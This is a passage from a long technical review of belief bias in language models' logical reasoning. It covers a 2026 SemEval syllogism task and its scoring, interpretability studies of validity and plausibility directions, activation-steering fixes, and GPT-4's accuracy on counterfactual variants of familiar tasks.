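The same habits distort another of the study's measures, how often a model gives the same verdict on the real-word and made-up-word versions of an argument. Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek V3.1 both did so 92.1 percent of the time, but DeepSeek was usually right on both versions, while Llama rejected nearly every argument.

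Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the models are better at logic than at judging plausibility, because the models' verdicts matched the validity labels 81.7 percent of the time and the believability labels only 56.2 percent. But the prompts contained no question about plausibility. A model that judged validity perfectly would match the believability labels on 51 percent of these problems, the share on which the two sets of labels agree.

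### Size, accuracy and reasoning training

Model size does not predict the bias well. The four Llama models, which range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, show no steady trend with size on either measure. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20B are similar in size, but only Gemma has a clear content effect.

More accurate models tended to have a smaller reported bias (Spearman correlation −0.565, p = 0.035). Part of this is arithmetic, since a model with few errors can't have a large gap. Among models below the top four, the pattern is weak when the groups are weighted equally. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is right 89 percent of the time and has a bias of 13 to 14 points, while Qwen3-Next Instruct is right 79 percent of the time and has a bias of at most 3 points.

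Reasoning training looks more promising at first, because GPT-OSS-20B and the two strongest Gemini models all reason before they answer. The Qwen3-Next models seem to contradict this, since the Thinking version was less accurate than the Instruct version and had a reported bias of 28 points. But the Thinking version rejected more than half of the valid arguments regardless of their content, which isn't belief bias. It accepted about 38 percent of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 44 percent of the other valid ones, and it rejected almost every invalid argument, including those with believable conclusions.

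Some of these rejections may reflect unreadable output rather than verdicts. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen models occasionally gave unreadable output, usually because they hit a length limit. The voting procedure that Poddar and colleagues describe counts a tie as "invalid", so a problem with no readable answers would probably count as a rejection too. If so, the awkward result for Qwen3-Next Thinking is weak evidence either way about reasoning training.

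### When almost every answer is right

Gemini 2.5 Flash made about eight errors in 1,920 verdicts, all on incongruent problems. With 99.6 percent accuracy, the gap between congruent and incongruent problems can be at most about 0.8 points, so the model's reported bias is as large as its accuracy allows.

Eight errors are too few to show whether belief caused them. All eight were rejections of valid arguments, and 58 of the 76 valid arguments are in the incongruent group. If the errors had fallen on valid arguments at random, all eight would have landed in that group about 11 percent of the time. The same argument often appeared under several prompts, which makes a coincidence even more likely. For GPT-OSS-20B, the reported bias of 0.8 points is barely larger than a discrepancy in the published tables, where its accuracy is 99.5 percent overall but averages 98.8 percent across the two groups.

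Near-perfect accuracy here is a ceiling effect. It shows that content rarely changes a model's verdict on problems this easy, but content may still affect how the model reaches that verdict. Harder arguments would leave more room for errors, and measuring confidence can reveal an effect that doesn't show up in accuracy. On simple inferences, for example, the models tested by Lampinen and colleagues were almost always right, but they were less confident when the correct answer was unbelievable.

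### A competition on content and form

In early 2026, SemEval, a long-running series of competitions in language processing, included a task on separating content from formal reasoning. Participants received 960 English syllogisms for training, labeled for validity and plausibility. In one item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from the premises.

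The task had four parts. In the simplest, systems judged the validity of 191 new English syllogisms. Another part added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to pick out the premises the conclusion depends on. The remaining two repeated these tests in 12 languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

The organisers' "total content effect" is broader than the content effect of Bertolazzi and colleagues. It is the average of two gaps:

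- The plausibility gap is the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments, calculated separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaged.
- The verdict gap is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, calculated separately for plausible and implausible arguments and then averaged.

All the differences are absolute values, so opposite biases can't cancel, but the result doesn't show the direction of a bias. Half of the measure is also not about plausibility. Suppose a system gets every valid argument right and 90 percent of the invalid ones, regardless of their content. Its plausibility gap is 0 and its verdict gap is 10 points, so its content effect is 5 by the organisers' measure.

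### How one error can cost 42 points

The SemEval web page describes the ranking score as a ratio of accuracy to total content effect. Kartáč and colleagues give the exact formula:

> score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + total content effect))

The score depends heavily on the units used for the effect. At 95 percent accuracy, an effect of 1 percentage point gives a score of 95 / (1 + ln 2), or about 56, while the same effect entered as a fraction, 0.01, gives about 94. The leaderboard used percentage points. Kartáč and colleagues had 95.29 percent accuracy and an effect of 3.21, for which the formula gives 39.09, and their official score was 39.08.

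Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, reproduce parts of the leaderboard that show how the penalty works in practice. Two systems with 99.48 percent accuracy on the English validity test, which is one error in 191, scored 57.68, so a single error lowered the score by 42 points. A system with 97.91 percent accuracy, or four errors, scored 95.81, which is 38 points higher. Its content effect was only 0.02, which is what one error in each of the four groups would produce.

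Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large an effect to expect from a system with no bias at all. If its true accuracy is the same in every group, its measured accuracies will still differ by chance, and because the differences are absolute values, they can't average out to zero. The expected total is approximately

> 200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

where *a* is the accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of problems in each group. With 98 percent accuracy and about 48 problems per group, this comes to 2.3 points, enough to cut the score to less than half that of a perfect system. When the team compared the submissions for the English validity test with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. A bigger test would help, but even with 1,000 problems, a single error would cost a perfect system more than 15 points.

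At this level of accuracy, disputed labels matter too. Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 errors on 500 training problems and attributed ten to incorrect labels. Only two were clear mistakes by the system. On the test set, four of its ten errors were clear mistakes. The team attributed the other six to ambiguities between Aristotelian and modern logic. This category covers valid arguments that lack the structure of a proper syllogism, as well as sentences with two readings. For example, "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flower is a plant or only that some flowers aren't.

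### Who does the reasoning

At least nine entries achieved a perfect score on the English validity test. One method was to have a language model extract the form of each argument and an ordinary program judge its validity. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite every argument in a standard pattern such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." Four types of statement and four arrangements of the terms allow 256 such patterns, of which 24 are valid, so a program can look up the answer in a table. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used the same kind of table. Kartáč and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, translate each sentence separately into logical notation and passed the formulas to a theorem prover. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, combined five language-model classifiers with a logic solver.

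The lookup table and the theorem prover are designed to check only an argument's form, so a low content effect in these systems is weak evidence about how the language model itself reasons. The model never judges whether the conclusion follows, and its beliefs can affect the verdict only by distorting the translation. Such results do show how well the model can identify form in ordinary sentences. Word meanings can still cause errors at this step. In one French item, "dog" and "canine" both became "chien", which left the argument with two categories instead of three, and the program rejected a valid argument.

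Kartáč and colleagues also tested their small model without the prover, on the 500 training problems:

| | Accuracy | Total content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model translates, prover decides | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Model judges the English argument | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |

The model could identify the form of most arguments but was much worse at working out what followed from that form, even when it had the formulas. Those formulas still contained meaningful names, such as "computer", so content could have interfered. The large content effects don't prove that it did, because a model that wrongly rejected valid arguments regardless of content, and made no other errors, would have a total content effect equal to its error rate. For the last row, that would be 20.8 points, very close to the reported value.

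Training a model to give the verdict itself is more informative. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a compact text classifier on 23,524 syllogisms. A rule-based program had generated most of these from the 256 patterns, using plausible, implausible and meaningless nouns. The classifier scored 100 on the English validity test, even without the training penalties they had designed to reduce bias. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, replaced real names with placeholders in the training data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached 96.34 percent accuracy. A neural network can evidently learn to judge syllogisms with little or no help from content when plausibility doesn't predict the answer in its training data. But Shaikh and colleagues' training data covered every pattern in the test, so their classifier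 may have learned something close to the lookup table, and its score doesn't show that it could handle unfamiliar forms of argument.

The best result for a model without special training or a logic program comes from Muhamad and colleagues, who also had Gemini 3 Flash judge the English arguments directly. The model was 98.43 percent accurate, with a total content effect of 2.13, close to the 2.0 points expected from an unbiased system of that accuracy. One of its few answers counted as errors may have been correct. From "no bikes are cars" and "all bikes are vehicles", it accepted "some vehicles are bikes", which Muhamad and colleagues present as plausibility bias. But the competition assumed, as Aristotle did, that every category has members, so the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. Kartáč and colleagues describe an argument of the same pattern as logically valid but not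 a proper syllogism.

Gemini 3 Flash is the newest model that any of these teams tested on its own, and none tested the frontier models released since the competition closed in February 2026. A test of those models would need harder arguments, because accuracy on syllogisms like these is already too close to perfect to show much bias.

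## How validity and plausibility are represented inside models

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied how content affects the way models reach verdicts by examining what happens inside ten models as they judge arguments. They found that the internal difference between "valid" and "invalid" resembles the one between "true" and "false", and they argue that this resemblance explains the content effect. The evidence for the resemblance is good, but it is less clear where the resemblance comes from and how much of the content effect it explains.

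### Answers with and without a chain of thought

The 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 pairs of premise types. The words come from ten sets of three nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each pair of premise types appears twice with each set, once with a true conclusion ("Some dogs are canines") and once with a false one ("Some dogs are cats"). About 42 percent of the syllogisms are valid.

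The models come from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and have 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each judged the arguments in two ways, with a one-word answer and with a chain of thought first. These are the results for the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues discuss most:

| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
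| Qwen2.5-32B, one word | 100.0% | 60.9% | 98.0% | 67.5% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 98.7% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 86.6% | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-14B, one word | 97.3% | 60.9% | 97.1% | 90.8% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 95.3% | 92.5% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.014 |

Across all ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for one-word answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with a chain of thought. The effect was smaller with a chain of thought in every model except Qwen3-32B, where it was small in both conditions (0.063 and 0.064).

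### Finding a direction for validity

As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that corresponds to validity:

1. They gave the model syllogisms and recorded each layer's activations at the last position before the answer.
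2. They sorted the syllogisms into those the model called valid and those it called invalid, and averaged the activations of each group.
3. They subtracted one average from the other.

> validity direction = mean(called valid) − mean(called invalid)

They found a plausibility direction in the same way, from 1,056 single statements that the model called true or false. Then they compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

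A direction that separates two groups may have no influence on the model's answers. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of the Pythia family of models, reports that internal representations become readable before they become causal. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested for influence by steering, or changing the activations while the model runs. They added the validity direction when the model had answered "invalid" and subtracted it when the model had answered "valid". This flipped almost no answers in the early layers and nearly all of them in the late layers. They compared directions only at layers where steering flipped more than 75 percent of answers.

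At those layers, the average cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.53 to 0.64 for the two main models, with and without a chain of thought, although the lower end is 0.48 in the paper's running text. The 0.53 to 0.64 range means the directions are 50 to 58 degrees apart, which is close for a space with so many dimensions but far from identical.

The team also computed directions for two control tasks. In one, the model decided whether a request was harmful or harmless. In the other, it decided whether one noun was a broader or narrower category than another, using the same thirty nouns as the syllogisms. The similarity between the validity and control directions ranged from −0.17 to 0.13.

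The team then tried cross-steering, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction while the model judged validity, and the validity direction while it judged plausibility. In nine of the ten models, each direction flipped more than 75 percent of the answers to the other task in at least one late layer. In Qwen3-4B, the figure reached only about 50 percent.

Finally, the team tested whether similarity predicts bias. Ten models, two ways of answering and three wordings of the prompt give 60 combinations, of which they kept 57. (In the other three, small models ignored the instruction to reason first.) The fitted equation was

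> content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (for one-word answers only)

The coefficient for similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but imprecise (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 1.01). An increase of 0.1 in similarity is associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. Answering without a chain of thought is associated with an increase of 0.19, so it matters much more than the differences in similarity between these models.

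### Does the method build in the similarity?

Sorting arguments by the model's own answers could mix plausibility into the validity direction, even if the model represents the two separately. A biased model accepts too many plausible arguments, so its "valid" group contains more true conclusions than its "invalid" group.

The published accuracies show how unevenly plausible conclusions were split between the groups. With one-word answers, Qwen2.5-32B called 169 of the test problems valid, and 114 of these (67 percent) had plausible conclusions. It called 215 invalid, and 81 of these (38 percent) had plausible conclusions. If it had made no mistakes, the shares would have been 46 and 54 percent.

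This kind of difference can distort a direction. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested many ways of reading a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service from a model's activations. In some of the training data, reviews that praised the service nearly always praised the food too. For methods that recognised praise for the service about equally well in Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting only the comments on food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the distance between good and bad service when the training data had this correlation, and by 28 percent or less when food and service were uncorrelated.

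The correlation in Klein's data was much stronger than the one here, though. A rough calculation suggests how much similarity a gap of 30 points (67 minus 38 percent, rounded) could produce. Suppose that validity and plausibility shift the activations in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts. The measured validity direction would then be the true one plus 0.30 times the plausibility shift, and its similarity to plausibility would be

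> 0.30 / √(1 + 0.30²) ≈ 0.29

This is about half of what Bertolazzi and colleagues found. To produce the full amount, plausibility would have to shift the activations just before the model gives its verdict more than twice as far as the verdict itself does.

The chain-of-thought results are stronger evidence that uneven groups aren't the main reason for the similarity, at least when the model reasons first. With a chain of thought, 53 percent of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 49 percent of those it called invalid. The similarity remained high even though the groups were almost balanced.

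An uneven mix of plausible and implausible arguments in each group could still explain part of the correlation between similarity and behaviour. A more biased model has more uneven groups, so its bias may be raising the measured similarity. A simple check would be to use equal numbers of plausible and implausible arguments in each group and see whether the correlation remains.

### A shared direction for saying yes

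"Valid" and "true" both express agreement, so a model might use one general direction for assent in both tasks even if it evaluates logic and facts separately. Because the activations come from the position just before the answer, they might also reflect preparation to write similar words. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes signals for a model's final answer from signals for an answer it is about to write.

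The controls exclude several simpler explanations. All the tasks ask for one of two words, so a two-way choice isn't enough to produce the similarity. Shared vocabulary and a similar template aren't enough either, because the category task has both in common with the syllogisms and its similarity to validity was low. Templates can matter a great deal. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), two directions for the same contrast had a similarity of 0.9995 when they came from the same prompt wording and only 0.37 when the wording differed. A very broad good-versus-bad direction is also unlikely, because "harmless" is a favourable verdict.

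Neither control, however, involves agreeing that something is correct, because the model only calls a request harmless or a noun the broader category. A better control would have the model judge whether a sum is right or a sentence is grammatical. Another option would be to replace "valid", "invalid", "true" and "false" with the letters A and B, assigned at random, so that the direction could not depend on the meaning of the answer words.

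Cross-steering doesn't settle the matter either. If two directions overlap, adding one also adds some of the other, and any vector that pushes the model towards "yes" should flip a "no" in both tasks. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report results for cross-steering with the control directions. Those results would at least have shown whether the flips are specific to plausibility.

The two explanations imply different kinds of bias. If a model confuses validity with plausibility, it judges an argument's logic partly by whether the conclusion is true. If it only has a shared direction for assent, it may assess the logic correctly, and plausibility may only shift its threshold for saying "valid", as Dube, Rotello and Heit proposed for people.

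Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the resemblance comes from training data. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises and therefore true conclusions, so models are rarely trained on valid arguments for false conclusions. This would fit either explanation and is close to Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that models adapt to what people usually write.

### High similarity with little bias

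Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the similarity between the directions (p = 0.625). A test on ten models could miss a modest change, but the similarity was high and cross-steering worked both with and without reasoning.

A content effect near zero is not good evidence that a model represents validity and plausibility separately, because a model can represent them along similar directions without giving biased answers.

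One possible reason is that reasoning makes the verdict clearer without reducing the pull of belief. In projections of Qwen2.5-32B's activations, many arguments lie near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" when the model answers at once. After a chain of thought, the two groups are tighter and further apart. The signal detection model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that belief moves the threshold by 1.5 units, centred on the midpoint between valid and invalid arguments:

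| | Accuracy when belief and logic agree | Accuracy when they disagree | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak discrimination (d′ = 1) | 89% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Strong discrimination (d′ = 4) | 99.7% | 89% | 0.10 |

Belief has the same influence in both rows, but it changes far fewer verdicts when the logical evidence is strong. Another possibility is that the chain of thought reduces the influence of belief during reasoning, and the similarity remains because the final answer is still a form of agreement. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured only the position just before the answer, so their results fit both accounts.

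### Adding the same vector to every argument

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They averaged the activations for all the syllogisms and subtracted the average for all the true-or-false statements, which gave a vector for the difference between the two tasks. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at one layer whenever the model judged an argument. The published averages imply these accuracies:

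| | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic disagree | Average | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before | 99% | 64% | 81.6% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, after | 86% | 79% | 82.2% | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 97% | 76% | 86.5% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 99% | 95% | 96.7% | 0.043 |

In Qwen2.5-32B, the vector raised accuracy by about 14 points where belief had been misleading and lowered it by about 13 where belief had helped, so it mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Qwen3-14B seems to have improved on both kinds of problem. However, its new accuracy, 96.70 percent, is identical to its reported accuracy with a chain of thought, so it could be a copying error. The team also chose the layer that gave the best results and describes no separate set of problems for choosing it, which probably makes the figures somewhat too high.

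They regard the result as further evidence that they have separated validity from plausibility. But the validity direction is the difference between two average activations, so adding the same vector to every argument cannot change it at that layer. Any benefit must come from what later layers do with the shifted activations. The vector may work more like a stronger instruction to judge the argument rather than the conclusion.

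### Steering that depends on the argument

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also began with a fixed vector. They computed it from 2,400 training arguments by subtracting the average activations for wrong verdicts from the average for correct ones, then tested it on another 2,400 arguments. At the best steering strength, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 58.2 to 73.6 percent and its content effect fell from 44.0 to 6.4 points. Their measure of the content effect, like SemEval's, includes the gap between valid and invalid arguments, so it isn't directly comparable with the one Bertolazzi and colleagues used.

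Adding the vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. This suggests that the vector mainly shifts the threshold for answering "valid". In two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no fixed strength gave a better ratio of accuracy to content effect than not using the vector.

The team then made the steering conditional with K-CAST, a method that compares the activations for a new argument with stored activations from training arguments whose validity is known. If most of the closest matches are valid, K-CAST steers the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 77.8 to 92.6 percent and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0 points. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy did not change and the content effect fell only from 7.1 to 5.2 points.

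The result for Llama suggests that its activations often contain enough information to identify a valid argument even when its answer is wrong. This fits the idea that content interferes mainly with the final answer. But the stored examples follow the same patterns as the test arguments, so the closest examples may match because they share a pattern rather than because the activations represent validity. K-CAST also relies on correct labels for its examples, so much of the logical judgement may come from the lookup rather than the model.

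Valentino and colleagues tested whether steering carries over to other reasoning tasks, using fixed vectors rather than K-CAST. One task, ProntoQA, requires deductions from several premises. Another, Rulebreakers, tests whether a model detects when a formally correct inference conflicts with the facts.

| | ProntoQA, before | ProntoQA, after | Rulebreakers, before | Rulebreakers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
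| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% | 53.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% | 52.2% | 92.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6% | 56.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The gains were small, and Gemma lost 10 points on ProntoQA. Since Rulebreakers requires attention to content, a vector that made models ignore content could hurt performance there. Steering mostly had little effect on ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2 to 4 percent in Llama and Qwen and by 9 to 12 percent in Gemma. Steering still worked when the team reworded the instructions.

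### Mapping activations to an abstract version

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) paired each English syllogism with an abstract version that replaced the content with letters, so "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". They then trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict the activations for an abstract argument from the activations for the ordinary one. The model processes each new argument twice. The first pass produces the activations that the Abstractors take as input, and the second blends their predictions into several middle layers.

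The main measure lowers accuracy in proportion to the bias:

> bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − gap between problems where belief and logic agree and problems where they disagree)

A model with 90 percent accuracy and a gap of 20 points would score 72. Across six models, the average score in English rose from 58.1 to 97.0. Mistral 7B gained the most, rising from 30.2 to 96.1. Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, did about as well as the Abstractors in two of the three models tested and worse in the third, Mistral.

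The Abstractors must do more than remove content. With them, all six models were more accurate on ordinary arguments than they had been on abstract ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, judged 83 percent of the abstract arguments correctly, but about 96 percent of the ordinary ones with the Abstractors. If the Abstractors only replaced words like "flowers" with X, accuracy should have been no higher than on the abstract arguments. The training procedure is the likely reason for the higher scores. It used only abstract examples that the model had judged correctly, and moved each prediction towards an example with the same validity and away from one with the opposite validity. The Abstractors could therefore learn to recognise validity themselves, so the scores overstate how well the original model reasons once content is removed.

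The training carried over to other languages. The average score rose from 47.8 to 85.6 in six languages with plentiful training text, including French and Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The Abstractors were trained only on English, so these gains show that they had not just memorised English words. The arguments were translations of the same kinds of syllogism, though, so this did not test new forms of reasoning.

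On exam questions about subjects such as geography and biology, accuracy fell sharply as the steering became stronger. It fell less on formal logic and abstract algebra, but did not generally improve there either. The steering can be switched off for other tasks, which limits the practical harm, but someone would still have to decide which questions should be answered by logic alone.

Maraia and colleagues found chain of thought much less effective than their own method, with an average score of 72.0 in English. In one case, a model accepted "No birds are cows" as following from "All cows are mammals" and "Some mammals are not birds". Its written reasoning included the fact that birds are not mammals, which is not in the premises. For Qwen3-14B, they reported a score of 83.1, whereas the results of Bertolazzi and colleagues convert to about 95. The difference may arise because Maraia and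 colleagues prompted for only a few sentences of reasoning and cut the output off at 512 tokens (pieces of words). A reasoning model could need more tokens to work through an argument.

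## Eleven familiar tasks under changed rules

The syllogism studies varied the content of a problem, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly varied its conventions. They took eleven tasks that language models could already do to some degree, changed one convention in each, and measured how far accuracy fell. They tested four models from early 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. Accuracy nearly always fell, in a few cases from almost perfect to almost zero. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conventions. The results support this, but it is much less clear from them whether those procedures amount to recalling answers.

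### Writing the assumptions into the task

Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function that depends on a set of assumed conditions:

> f_w(x) = y

Here f is the task, x is the input, w is the set of conditions and y is the correct answer. For addition, w includes the number base. A counterfactual variant keeps f and changes only w.

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, with nothing to carry. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100. The 7 + 2 in the right column makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so you write another 0 and carry 1, which becomes the first digit of the answer.

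If the two versions are equally hard, Wu and colleagues argue, any drop in accuracy reflects overfitting to the default. In the same notation, the comprehension check is a simpler task, g, with an input x′ that satisfies

> g_default(x′) ≠ g_new(x′)

The check is sometimes easy to pass. In one task, the prompt gives new coordinates for north, south, east and west, and the model passes if it can write them down, which it could do by copying from the prompt.

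### GPT-4 on all eleven tasks

GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models overall. The table gives its accuracy when it was asked to think step by step, except for writing programs, where the team did not use that instruction. A range shows its accuracy across several variants of the same task.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2% | 38.6–74.0% | 90–100% |
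| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Writing a program | Lists count from 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 78.1% |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Five other word orders | 76.0% | 66–70% | 95–100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | False premises | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects in a room | Compass directions moved | 98.0% | 9–71% | 100% |
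| Drawing an object with code | Upside down or rotated | 86.0% | 47–52% | 87–99% |
| Finding guitar chords | One or two strings retuned | 42.5% | 10–26% | 100% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | 20 other keys | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

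### Addition in five bases

The team tested 1,000 sums in each base. For the check, GPT-4 had to give the number that comes after each of 200 numbers. Half of the 200 ended in the base's highest digit, so adding one required a carry, and half ended in 0.

| Base | Immediate answer | Step by step | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
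| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 could clearly count in these bases, and in base 16 it counted perfectly but still got a quarter of the sums wrong. The weaker models' results are harder to interpret, because a model that counted in base 10 would still score 50 percent on the base-9 check by getting the numbers ending in 0 right. Claude scored 47.5 percent and PaLM 2 scored 53.5 percent. Both got fewer than 3 percent of the base-9 sums right, possibly because they never switched to base 9.

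The sums differed somewhat across bases. Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answer differed from the base-10 answer, so every sum in bases 8 and 9 involved a carry, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none. This makes little difference for GPT-4, because even if all its base-10 errors were on sums with a carry, it got at least 97 percent of the sums with a carry right.

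### Python with lists that start at 1

Python numbers positions from 0, so `"qrstu"[4]` gives "u". Wu and colleagues described an invented language, ThonPy, that numbers them from 1, as real languages such as MATLAB and R do, so the same expression gives "t". The checks were one-line expressions like this one.

In one version of the task, GPT-4 had to predict the output of short programs. On the 113 test cases where Python and ThonPy give different results, its accuracy fell from 73.5 percent in Python to 24.8 percent in ThonPy. In the other version, it had to write the programs. On the 53 problems for which a correct Python solution would fail in ThonPy, its first-attempt accuracy fell from 82.5 to 40.5 percent. The gap was narrower when GPT-4 had ten attempts at each problem. It wrote at least one correct program for 93.3 percent of the problems in Python and 64.9 percent in ThonPy.

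GPT-4 may have understood ThonPy's new numbering but applied it unreliably. It scored 90.9 percent on the ThonPy checks. The checks involve one operation, but a program may look up list items many times in a loop. If GPT-4 makes errors independently at each step, at the rates seen in the checks (0.3 percent in Python and 9.1 percent in ThonPy), about a dozen steps would be enough to explain the whole drop in predicting outputs. A short loop can easily contain that many. GPT-3.5 probably had not understood the numbering, because its score on the checks fell from 94.1 percent in Python to 25.9 percent in ThonPy.

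### Logic with false premises

The logic task is the one that varies content. One team member rewrote the premises of 81 problems, and another verified the result. In an invented example in the paper, the premises are that all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants. The prompt instructs the model to assume no other knowledge and decide whether "all corgis are plants" is necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. For the check, the model chooses whether "all corgis are reptiles" or "all corgis are mammals" is definitely true. The first statement is one of the premises, so the model can pass this check by copying, too.

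GPT-4 solved 80 of the original problems and 67 of the rewritten ones. The team had chosen originals in which GPT-4 judged every premise true and its judgment of the conclusion matched the correct answer, so it could have solved all of them by judging the conclusion alone. The drop of 16 percentage points is therefore a content effect, measured from a baseline where GPT-4's prior judgments always helped.

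A second analysis used 1,204 unmodified problems. The team asked each model whether it considered the premises and conclusion true, false or uncertain, and used the answers to predict which problems it would solve. All four models did better when they considered more of the premises true and when their opinion of the conclusion matched the correct answer. They did worse when they considered more premises false or uncertain. Most of these effects were statistically significant.

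### Chess with two pieces swapped

In the chess task, GPT-4 had to say whether an opening of four moves was legal. In the variant, the knights and bishops swap starting squares. GPT-4 always gave the right starting squares for these pieces, but its accuracy on the openings fell from 87.8 to 53.6 percent. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would give 50 percent, and 53.6 percent is not significantly better than that.

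The result gives no sign that GPT-4 could apply its knowledge of the new position, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 did instead. According to the paper, each opening was legal from one starting position and illegal from the other, so a model that assumed the ordinary starting position should have been wrong nearly every time. But the sample prompt for the variant includes "Nfe2", a knight move from the f-file to e2 that is impossible from either position. A model that ignored the swap would correctly reject this opening. If many of the openings were like this, a score near 50 percent could come from guessing, rejecting almost everything or ignoring the swap.

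### Common and rare variants

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. The need for digits beyond 0–9 doesn't explain this, because base 16 adds six and base 11 adds only one. The other three models showed the same pattern, though their accuracy was often very low in all four bases.

The room task shows a similar pattern. GPT-4 placed all the objects correctly in 71 percent of rooms when north and south were swapped, but in 9 to 24 percent when the directions changed in other ways. GPT-4 had probably seen many examples of the north-south swap, because the vertical axis in some plotting libraries runs opposite to the team's default.

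The evidence from guitars is weaker. Among the retuned guitars, GPT-4 did best with "drop D", a popular tuning that lowers one string, scoring 25.8 percent. But it scored 24.2 percent, or two fewer chords out of 120, with an unusual tuning that raises a different string. For the unusual tunings, accuracy depended more on how far the strings were from their normal notes.

These comparisons suggest that models do better under conditions they have seen more often, though nobody outside the companies that train them knows how often each condition appears in the training text. A rare convention also tends to make the correct answer less probable as text, and these tasks don't separate the effect of the rare convention from that of the less probable answer.

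### Recalled sums or an unreliable method

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 longer sums, with these results:

| Digits per number | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 32.2% | 87.1% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 14.6% | 83.4% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

As sums get longer, accuracy falls much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. The paper presents this as a sign of memorisation, because a longer sum is no harder if the model has memorised the answer.

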